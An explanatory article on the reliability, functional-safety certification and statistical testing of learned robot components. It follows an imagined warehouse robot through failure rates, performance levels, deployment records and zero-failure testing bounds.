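# Reliability, certification and field maintenance of learned components in robots

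## What is a learned robot component, and what do reliability and certification mean for it?

A learned component is a part of a robot's perception or control whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. To build a typical one, such as a person detector, engineers show a neural network many thousands of labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (the weights) until its answers match the labels. The finished weights then go into the robot.

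Reliability engineering, which estimates how often machines fail, developed around parts that wear out, such as bearings and relays. In certification, a manufacturer or an independent test house shows that a product meets a published standard, and for software this usually starts from a list of written requirements. A trained network has no moving parts, and no such list specifies its individual decisions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, acknowledges in its introduction that it is hard to explain why a machine-learned function behaves as it does and to guarantee its performance. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an identical national edition.

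### Where learned components sit in a robot

In one common design, the learned component is a module with a narrow job, and conventional software does the rest. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an aviation example, a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a closed part of an airport. A camera feeds images to a network trained to spot No Entry signs. A small program then checks the results for twelve successive images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection, and an ordinary controller raises the alert. The network's output is either "sign" or "no sign", which an engineer can compare with the truth.

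The other design uses a single learned component, called a policy, to turn sensor readings such as camera images, and sometimes a spoken or written instruction, into motor commands. The policy need not produce any intermediate output, such as "box, 40 centimetres ahead", that an engineer could check separately. Many robots combine the two designs, and a humanoid may run several policies at once. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has separate chapters on models for manipulation and models for whole-body motor control, and a further part on connecting them in one machine.

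The example throughout is an imagined warehouse robot, an arm with a gripper on a wheeled base. It drives between shelves, picks goods and packs them into boxes while people work in the same aisles. Its learned person detector is a module that finds people in the camera images and passes their positions to a conventional planner, which slows the robot or steers it around them. Its learned grasping policy converts images of the shelf directly into arm movements. The robot also carries a certified laser scanner with no learned components. The scanner sweeps a beam in a horizontal plane at about shin height, measures the distance to whatever the beam hits, and stops the robot when anything comes too close. It cannot distinguish a worker from a pallet, but stopping the robot does not require this.

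The scanner is a safety-rated monitor, a conventional, certified device or program that limits or stops the robot whatever the learned component commands. Siemens researchers built an arrangement of this type, described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026). They placed a certified light curtain, which reports when something breaks its beams, along the open side of a humanoid's work cell. An uncertified balancing policy kept the robot on its feet inside the cell.

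ISO/IEC distinguish between AI inside a safety-related function and a function without AI that guards AI-controlled equipment. The warehouse robot belongs to the second type as long as the scanner alone controls the emergency stop. If the designer finds the scanner too sensitive and lets the person detector override it when the obstacle is only a pallet, the detector becomes part of what protects people and has to meet requirements that did not apply to it before.

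### Failure rates and safety functions

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. If motors of a certain type fail on average once in 10,000 hours, their failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the inverse, 10,000 hours, is their mean time between failures. The mean time is the inverse of the failure rate only while the rate is constant. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, place this period in the middle of a component's life, after burn-in and before wear sets in. With a constant rate λ, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). The motor therefore has a 99.9% chance of surviving an eight-hour shift, but only a 37% chance of reaching its own mean time between failures. The mean describes a population of motors in mid-life, so any one motor may fail sooner.

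Many failures put nobody at risk. If the scanner's laser fails and a self-test stops the robot, the owner loses some working time. But if a fault prevents the scanner from sending a stop signal, nothing visible happens until someone steps in front of the robot. Engineers therefore start with the hazards, which are possible sources of harm such as a swinging arm or a heavy moving base, and ask which functions protect people from them. A safety function is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers, gives the example of preventing a machine from starting unexpectedly while an operator is in the danger zone. In the warehouse robot, stopping for a person is a safety function, but picking up a bottle usually isn't. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023),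 the current edition of ISO 13849-1, covers only the safety-related part of a control system.

A safety function runs from the sensor through the control logic to whatever stops the motion, and a failure in any part can disable it. Its dangerous failure rate (PFH or PFHd in the standards) is the expected number of failures per hour that leave it unable to act. Designers calculate this rate by adding the rates of the parts. In a worked example for an emergency stop that Ding and colleagues reproduce, the rates are 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the detection side, 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ for the safety controller and 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ for the two contactors, heavy switches that cut the power. The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, or one dangerous failure in roughly 136 million hours. They could not give a total for their humanoid. Cutting the power would make a walking robot fall over, so a wireless link and the balancing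 policy replace the contactors, and neither the policy nor the onboard computer that receives the stop signal has an established failure rate.

Two scales grade safety functions by this number. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, though SIL 4 does not occur in machinery. Hauke and colleagues give the bands below for the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The third column converts them into years of continuous running.

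| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

A risk assessment determines which level a function needs. To reach that level, the function must meet the required failure rate as well as the standard's requirements for software and for avoiding design errors. Suppose the warehouse robot's stop function only just meets PL d, at 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. One robot running day and night would have a dangerous failure once in 114 years on average, but a fleet of a thousand would have almost nine a year. Each failure leaves a robot without its emergency stop, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on who walks past before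 a technician or a self-test finds the fault.

### Why weights do not wear out and still fail

The rates in the table are for random failures. IEC 61508, as quoted by Lundteigen and Rausand, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure has a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. According to the IEC's online dictionary, an engineer can reproduce a systematic failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. Replacing a worn relay fixes a random failure, but replacing a controller doesn't fix a systematic one if the new controller runs the same faulty program.

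Trained weights do not wear out. Pai explains that a model that stops learning once it is in use always gives the same response to the same input, so a wrong answer today will be wrong next year. In this sense, the model's errors are systematic. If the warehouse robot's detector misses a worker in a reflective jacket crouching behind a pallet truck, it will miss the same view every time, and so will every other robot in the fleet that uses those weights. Unlike motors, which do not all fail at once, copies of a detector share the same blind spots from the first day. These blind spots usually come from training data that left out important cases.

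Chance enters through the world. Pai defines a model's probability of failure by going through all possible inputs, picking out those that the model gets wrong, and adding up how often they occur:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x that the model answers incorrectly.

The failure probability can depend heavily on P(x), as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the detector misses every crouching worker and nobody else. In a warehouse where one encounter in 10,000 involves a crouching worker, it misses one person in 10,000. If the operator then moves the robot to a site where staff restock the bottom shelves all day and one encounter in 100 involves a crouching worker, the failure probability rises a hundredfold, even though the weights are unchanged.

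For this reason, a reliability figure for a learned component means little without its operating domain, the stated conditions (places, lighting, objects, people, weather) in which the robot or component is meant to work. This is also called the "operational design domain". According to Pai, defining it properly takes a careful description of how often the various inputs occur as well as a list of them. The idea has a precedent in conventional machinery, where Hauke and colleagues name use in the wrong environment as a source of systematic failure.

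Some specialists use the words differently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, call AI perception inherently probabilistic and contrast it with the deterministic behaviour that industrial standards require. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) goes further, stating that all machine-learned models suffer from random error because they are stochastic by nature. Much of the disagreement is about where the chance comes in. Chance affects training, since a different sample of images would have produced different weights, and it affects which scenes the robot meets. Once the weights are frozen, though, the response to a given image is fixed.

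That statement needs qualification. Some policies use random numbers to choose an action, so an identical scene can lead to different movements. Radiation can flip a bit in the computer's memory, which is an ordinary random hardware failure. Dust on a lens or an ageing camera changes the images that reach an unchanged network.

The distinction also determines which remedies work. Duplication is the classic defence against random failure, and Huang and colleagues run perception, computing and control on two boards in parallel, aiming for PL d under ISO 13849. Duplicate boards help when one breaks, but two boards with the same weights will overlook the same crouching worker at the same moment.

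Engineers have long disagreed about whether a systematic failure should have a rate at all. According to a note in IEC 61508, reproduced in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can predict the rates of failures from random hardware faults with reasonable accuracy, but not the rates of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee. Safety standards therefore set no numerical failure target for software and judge it mainly by its development process. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues for an exception for components derived from data, because they are likely to contain leftover faults and good techniques exist for estimating how often operation will trigger those faults.

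The case for the exception is fairly strong, because without a numerical estimate nobody can compare a detector with the level its job requires. If the warehouse detector misses one person in 10,000 and encounters 20 people an hour, it will average 0.002 misses an hour, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for PL d. But the estimate holds only for the mix of people and poses it was based on. A relay's failure rate is less limited in this way.

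### Task, injury and proof

When people argue about whether a robot is "ready", they are often asking different questions: whether it finishes its task, whether it can injure someone, or whether anybody can demonstrate either point to an outsider. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that act through learned models, separates task capability, safety and evidence. This separation is useful because a high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures, and a plain completion rate counts a job done dangerously as a success. In the warehouse robot's log, a pick during which the arm swept past a worker's head looks like any other completed pick. A robot that froze whenever something moved would have a clean injury record but fill very few boxes.

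A safety function can perform well without proof that it is reliable. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues tested also has an onboard lidar, a laser distance sensor, which makes it stop for obstacles. They left this stop out of their safety argument. It may work well, but nobody had established its performance level, how many of its own dangerous faults it would detect, or whether it was independent of the rest of the robot. The gap between performance and proof is wider for learned components. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify and validate machine-learned subsystems in safety-critical applications.

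Such proof usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the warehouse robot might claim that it will not strike a person walking in a lit aisle, citing the scanner's certificate, measured stopping distances and test records. The claim covers only that robot, running those model weights in that kind of aisle. If the owner moves the robot to a cold store where the lenses fog up, somebody has to go through the argument again.

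A robot that fails at its task too often costs more in human intervention than it saves in labour, and the employer or the authorities may shut down a robot that can injure people. A reliable and safe robot may still go unused if nobody can demonstrate that it is reliable and safe, because a customer's safety officer, an insurer or a regulator then has no grounds for approving it.

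## How reliable are learned robots at work, and how reliable must they be?

Whether a robot saves more labour than it requires depends largely on how often it fails at its task and how long each failure delays it. Reliability here means finishing the job, which is separate from keeping people safe.

### Success over many steps

Suppose the warehouse robot needs 20 steps to pack an order, such as driving to the shelf, finding the bottle and grasping it. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently, the whole order succeeds with probability p²⁰. At 99% per step, the robot completes 82% of its orders. At 99.9%, it completes 98%. To complete 99% of its orders, it would need about 99.95% success on each step.

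A robot that does well on single tasks can therefore still fail often over a series of them. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of policies that follow written instructions, reports that a better fine-tuning recipe raised the average success rate of one such policy, OpenVLA, from 76.5% to 97.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. At that rate, a robot would complete 20 tasks in a row only 56% of the time.

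If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same odds, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, and the order succeeds 99.8% of the time. But the odds are often different on the second try. Because its weights are fixed, a policy that misjudges a shiny bag may well misjudge it again, unless the first attempt moved the bag or the policy acts partly at random.

### Availability and time to repair

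Availability is the share of time a machine is able to work. Engineers calculate it from the mean time between failures and the mean time to repair, which is how long it takes to get the machine going again:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

For a learned robot, a "repair" may just mean that someone picks up a dropped bottle and presses restart. Suppose the robot attempts one task a minute and each recovery takes five minutes. At 99% success, it works for 100 minutes on average between failures, so its availability is about 95% and it needs help four or five times in an eight-hour shift. At 99.9%, its availability is 99.5% and it needs help about once every two shifts.

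Ordinary breakdowns can take up less working time than the failures of a learned policy. A motor fault that happens every 500 hours and takes four hours to fix takes up 0.8% of the working time. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time loses nearly 5% to interruptions that would not normally be logged as breakdowns.

### Coffee, laundry and boxes

Some of the most detailed figures for learned manipulation come from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot policies. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's robots improved through practice. The tests used a fixed pair of arms with simple grippers and three cameras.

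In each round of training, the robot attempts the task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A second network learns from these records to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. An action counts as good if this prediction improves more than expected after it. The engineers then retrain the policy on all the actions, each labeled good or bad, and prompt it only for good actions when the robot is at work.

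The company ran the evaluation itself, and human raters judged the attempts. Every task had a time limit:

| Task | What counted as success | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt or shorts | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | Above 90% |
| Button-up shirt | Folded and stacked within 500 seconds | Below 90% |
| Double espresso | All steps within 200 seconds, with no critical mistake such as a spill | Above 90% |
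| Cardboard box | Folded, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

On the shirt and espresso tasks, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

The robot's long runs are impressive but hard to turn into a failure rate. It made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruptions. Thirteen hours is enough time for 234 attempts of 200 seconds each, and at 90% success about 23 would fail. The main text gives no count of drinks, failures or interventions for the espresso run, so a reader cannot tell whether the robot did better than that or who cleaned up after any failures.

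Time limits can make the success rates understate how reliable the robot would be at work. Most of the failures in box assembly happened because the policy ran out of time. A box that takes 610 seconds counts as a failure in the table but delays a factory by only ten seconds, whereas a dropped coffee handle may need a person to step in. The success rates therefore can't go straight into the availability formula, which depends on how many failures stop the robot. Amin and colleagues also acknowledge that their system is not fully autonomous, since it relies on people to label attempts, intervene and reset the scene during training.

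### A humanoid on a car line

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, provides a longer record from a production line. BMW Group says the humanoid Figure 02 successfully inserted sheet-metal parts into fixtures there during a first trial of several weeks. Its maker, Figure, then ran a longer deployment. Collision Repair Mag reports that the robot took three sheet-metal parts from containers and placed them in a welding fixture, where conventional industrial robots welded them. The line allowed 84 seconds per cycle, of which loading took 37. The robot had to place some parts within five millimetres of the right position in two seconds. Over 1,250 operating hours, it loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into more than 30,000 cars.

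This record gives totals for both parts and hours, which many demonstrations do not, so a rough check is possible. A line running nonstop at 84 seconds per cycle would have needed about 160,000 parts in 1,250 hours. The robot loaded a little over half that number. Breaks, stops elsewhere on the line, slow cycles and robot failures could all account for the gap, but the published totals do not separate them.

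Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placement per shift, and heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* gives the target for human interventions as zero. At full pace, an eight-hour shift involves about 1,000 parts, so a robot at exactly 99% would misplace about ten and, to meet the intervention target, would have to correct them all without help. According to Assembly Magazine, Figure did not share data on how well the robots performed against these targets. Some articles about the deployment put the targets so close to the totals that a hurried reader could mistake 99% for a result.

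Figure says more about hardware failures, though it still gives no count. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* mentions "minimal hardware failures" and names the forearm as the part that failed most. The forearm fits three directions of movement into a tight, hot space. According to heise, it also held a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure's engineers redesigned it so that the main computer controls the wrist directly. The learned policy that directed the arm's movements has no published failure count from the same 1,250 hours.

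### Noticing a failure while it happens

More training is one way to raise reliability. Engineers can also build systems around an existing policy, an approach Agia (2026) examines in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis that brings together papers from 2023 to 2025.

A robot can only call for help if something detects that it is in trouble. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, checks for two symptoms, the first of which is erratic behaviour. The policies it monitors plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each new plan overlaps with the one before. Successive plans roughly agree when the policy is working well. In a situation the policy can't handle, it may plan to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again.

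Sentinel draws a batch of possible plans at each point and measures how far the whole spread has shifted since the last batch. Comparing single plans would not work because these policies choose partly at random and may have several good options. Sentinel adds up the shifts during the task and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Agia ran the robot on tasks it could do, 50 times in simulation or ten times on the real machine, and took the value that 95% of those successful runs stayed below, so the monitor needs no examples of failure. In theory, this also limits false alarms to about 5% of successful runs if conditions stay the same, but it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch.

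The other symptom is a robot that does the wrong thing, such as stalling or putting an object in the wrong place, while its plans remain consistent with each other. For these cases, Sentinel sends video of the task so far to a vision-language model, a general AI model that answers questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making progress. In the original experiments, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow for a robot about to knock something over but acceptable for one that is stuck. The model needed video; given only a single image in the box-closing test, it classed every successful run as a failure.

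The two detectors complement each other. In simulated tasks where the robot mostly failed without moving erratically, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures, while the two together caught 93%. Agia also tried Sentinel on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. The system caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

Ten runs of each kind give only a rough estimate, but suppose the false-alarm rate is one in ten. In the chair test half the runs failed, so nearly every alarm was genuine. At the same rate, a warehouse robot that succeeds 99% of the time would produce about ten false alarms for each real failure, so a monitor needs a lower false-alarm rate as the policy improves. If each of these alarms stopped the robot for five minutes, availability would fall from 95% to about 65%, but it would stay near 94% if a remote operator could dismiss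 a false alarm in ten seconds.

### Finding the cause in the training data

A monitor does not show why the robot failed, but an engineer can look for the cause in the policy's training data, usually recordings of people performing the task by remote control. Agia's second method, CUPID, estimates which of these demonstrations helped or harmed the robot's performance.

CUPID uses calculus to estimate how the robot's performance would change if each demonstration were removed and the robot retrained. Retraining and testing the robot separately for every demonstration would take far too long. The engineer runs the robot a number of times (25 in the real-world experiments) and scores each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action the robot took, the method calculates how much each demonstration pushed the policy towards that action. It then weights these influences by the runs'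 scores and adds them up for each demonstration. A demonstration that mostly pushed the policy towards the actions seen in failed runs gets a low total, and the engineer can delete it and retrain.

In an experiment by Agia, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like holder. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and moved. The policy learned to slide. When the weight inside the bin was redistributed, a change the robot could not see, sliding failed every time. CUPID, a method for selecting training demonstrations, traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. After retraining on the data CUPID selected, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

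In another, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The background colour in the training data happened to correlate with the direction of the pull, and the policy had learned to rely on the colour. It succeeded 44% of the time. Removing the misleading demonstrations raised its success rate to 84%.

Each of these rates comes from 25 trials, so the margins of error are wide. The gains also depend on the task. In one simulated task, deleting almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while in another, about 15% of the data was enough. Human ratings were a poor guide to which demonstrations to keep. A rival method selected demonstrations that people had rated more highly, but the resulting policies were no better and often worse.

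Practice can also remove a known fault. Amin and colleagues started with a policy that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it got the fold right 97% of the time. CUPID needs far fewer runs on the robot, but it works only with behaviour that someone has already demonstrated. If nobody had demonstrated picking up the bin, deleting the sliding demonstrations would have left the robot with nothing to learn from. Both approaches address failures that have already appeared, and both produce new weights that someone has to test again.

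### Planning so that one step does not spoil the next

The steps of a task often depend on each other, although the calculation at the start treated them as independent. If a robot needs a hook to pull a distant block closer, how it grips the hook determines whether it can reach the block, so a successful grip can still make the task fail.

Agia's method for this problem, STAP, trains each skill separately, along with an estimate of its chance of success in a given situation and a model of how the skill changes the scene. Before the robot moves, the planner uses these to compare many combinations of grips, positions and distances, and chooses the one with the highest product of success chances. It multiplies the chances because a sum can hide a step that is certain to fail. If nine skills are certain to succeed and a tenth is certain to fail, their chances add up to nine, the same as for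 ten skills at 90% each, but the first plan never works and the second works about 35% of the time.

A later system, Text2Motion, uses a large language model to propose a sequence of skills for a plain-language request, such as "get two primary-colored objects onto the rack", and uses STAP to check whether the robot can physically carry out the sequence. On simulated table-top tasks it succeeded 82% of the time, against 13% for earlier language-based planners. On the two tasks that tested long sequences most directly, methods that chose one skill at a time completed 50% to 80% of the intermediate goals but finished the whole task at most 20% of the time, so a brief observation would probably have made them look reliable.

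All of these figures come from simulation. The planner also has to know where the relevant objects are before it starts, which is harder on a warehouse shelf with half-hidden goods.

### When people can rescue the robot cheaply

Is 99.9% really necessary? Amin and colleagues consider success rates above 90% good enough for practical uses such as making coffee in an office or assembling boxes in a factory. There is a reasonable economic case for this view, because availability depends on recovery time as much as on the success rate. At one task a minute:

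| Success rate | Availability with 5-minute recovery | Availability with 30-second recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Cutting recovery time from five minutes to 30 seconds does as much for availability as cutting the failure rate tenfold. A company that struggles to improve its policy might do better to hire remote operators and give them good controls. If robots succeed at 90% of their tasks and each rescue takes 30 seconds, one operator could in theory look after about 20 robots. In practice the number would be lower, because failures happen at random and some robots would have to wait.

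How far the argument applies depends on the robot's surroundings. An office coffee machine can stand idle for five minutes without much harm, but on the BMW line a five-minute stop lasts more than three production cycles, and every station that depends on the welded part may have to wait. The robot needed 37 seconds of each 84-second cycle to load its parts, so a 30-second rescue might just fit into the remaining 47. A target of zero interventions makes sense under those conditions, though a stock of ready-loaded parts between stations would allow a looser one.

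Quick rescue also works only if someone can see the failure and undo it. Spilled coffee is easy to see. But if the warehouse robot seals the wrong bottle in a box, it keeps working, its availability stays at 100%, and nobody notices the mistake until the customer opens the box.

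## How much testing would prove that a failure rate is low enough?

If a warehouse robot fails one pick in a hundred, its owner can estimate the failure rate usefully within a few days. Dangerous failures have to be far rarer, so a test may well end without one. Engineers then have to work out how much the absence of dangerous failures proves about their rate.

### The zero-failure bound

If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Engineers therefore look for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

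e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

This rate is the 95% upper limit. At any higher rate, fewer than one test in 20 would run for T hours without a failure.

The upper edge of PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing that a robot meets it takes about 3 million failure-free hours. One robot working 5,000 hours a year would need 600 years, while a fleet of 1,000 would need about seven months. The upper edge of PL e is ten times stricter, so the same fleet would need six years.

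Any failure during the test increases the number of hours required. With one failure the upper limit rises to about 4.7/T, and with two to about 6.3/T, so the PL d claim would need 4.7 or 6.3 million hours. A robot that only just meets the requirement will probably not pass. At exactly 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure, compared with 74% for a robot with a tenth of that failure rate. The manufacturer therefore has to build a robot much more reliable than required to have a fair chance of demonstrating that it meets the requirement.

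If n independent trials all succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability p is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Twenty successes out of 20 therefore show only that p is below about 14%. Agia's monitor caught all ten failures in the chair test, but that result is also compatible with a monitor that misses a quarter of failures. Showing a 99.9% success rate takes about 3,000 trials without failure, or 50 hours at one task a minute, which is feasible for a company.

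Proving that a person detector is good enough to protect people takes far more testing. If the warehouse robot meets 20 people an hour and every miss counts as a dangerous failure, PL d allows one miss in 20 million encounters. The test would need 60 million encounters without a miss, and someone would have to check each one.

### Why the strictest targets are out of reach

Civil aviation requires some equipment to have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a thousandth of the highest rate PL d allows. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and one running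 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

One apparent shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an earlier experiment and found that one program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy can make failures much rarer if the programs fail independently, but independence is hard to confirm by testing. If two programs each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. If they share a weakness, they might instead fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, see no joint failure and wrongly conclude that they were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that the paper describes, 27 separately written versions of a program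 failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on similar pictures may also fail on the same inputs.

The infeasibility argument applies to failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable. That range includes all of PL e but not the upper edge of PL d, where a large fleet could in principle do the required testing.

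Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with test results. For an observer with no prior view, the chance that a program survives another t hours after T hours without failure is T/(T + t). This is one half when t equals T, so after a seven-month trial without a dangerous failure, the fleet's owner could give only even odds on another seven months without one.

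A short test adds little to what the observer already believed. To conclude from a thousand failure-free hours that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, an observer must have more or less believed that before the test. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A detector may well have similar blind spots that appear only in very rare scenes.

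Later writers turned this into a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set one. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing its owner can pay for.

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, which took the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the benchmark for self-driving cars. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the cars meet this benchmark would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if it were close to the benchmark, because the estimate would have to be based on about 96 deaths.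 Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could provide useful evidence about them.

Derek Jones objected to the figure of 100 cars on a system-safety mailing list, pointing out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, and that evidence from a large fleet only becomes available after it is allowed. This seems right, and it applies equally to the seven-month trial with 1,000 warehouse robots, since somebody has to let them work among people before the result is known. A robot maker can avoid part of the problem by letting a certified scanner protect people while the learned detector runs alongside it, so that the detector accumulates hours before anyone depends on it.

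### What the bound takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the testers notice every failure. A failed grasp is easy to see, but when a detector misses a worker, the worker usually walks past unharmed and nothing appears in the log. If testers notice only a share d of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(dT). At d = 10%, the PL d claim needs 30 million hours of testing instead of 3 million. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than computing it. A person may have to check camera images by eye.

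The trials also have to be independent. A camera that records a worker for 100 frames has captured one encounter, and the detector's outputs for those frames will be similar. If a tester counts 3,000 correct frames as 3,000 trials, the miss probability appears to be below 0.1%. But at 100 frames per encounter, those frames cover only 30 encounters, which is enough to show only that the miss probability is below about 10%.

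Software failures were known to cluster long before neural networks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a system's inputs can drift into a region where it fails and stay there for a while. For example, a self-driving car might make a string of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. They calculated how much confidence an assessor who suspects such clustering can claim. In certain scenarios, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. A plausible reason is that an unreliable system whose failures cluster can also run for a long time without failing before the next cluster. They also found that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level, a long run of good results eventually makes the assessor less confident that the system is reliable enough.

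Another assumption is that test conditions match working conditions. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use reliability figures from one environment to predict reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software. For the warehouse detector, three million failure-free hours in bright, tidy warehouses prove little about its reliability in a dim one where staff crouch at the bottom shelves. A policy that controls movement can also create unfamiliar conditions, when a small mistake leaves the arm in an unusual position and makes the next mistake more likely. Agia lists these compounding errors among the problems of deployed policies.

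Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout the test. Strictly speaking, installing new weights restarts the test, so a company that updates its robots every month would never complete seven months of testing.

Strigini concedes that these assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a company that cannot support its claim even under such favorable assumptions cannot support it in practice.

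### Starting from a prior belief

Engineers already know something about a robot before they test it, because they have analysed the design, run simulations and built similar machines. A Bayesian calculation can take this knowledge into account, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible failure rate. Few people could justify such a distribution, and the result depends heavily on it when a test produces no failures.

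Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which only requires the assessor to state a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test, so any other prior that fits would give at least as much.

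For a test without failures, it is fairly easy to see what the worst case looks like. Suppose the required rate is r, which is higher than ε. The belief θ all sits at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ sits just above r, where the system fails the requirement by a hair and is hardest to catch. Zhao and colleagues count miles. In hours, the formula is:

confidence that the rate is at most r = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT))

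The table applies it to a required rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a goal of 10⁻⁷, with a fleet of 1,000 robots working 5,000 hours a year:

| Belief before the test that the rate is at most 10⁻⁷ | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 8 months |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 4 months |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 2 months |
| 95% | none | none |

A strong belief at the start shortens the test considerably and could make testing self-driving cars feasible, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). The drawback, shown in the last row, is that an assessor who is sure enough at the start need not test at all. The goal also has to be stricter than the requirement. If both were 10⁻⁶, the worst case would compare a robot exactly at the limit with one just above it, and no amount of testing could distinguish them.

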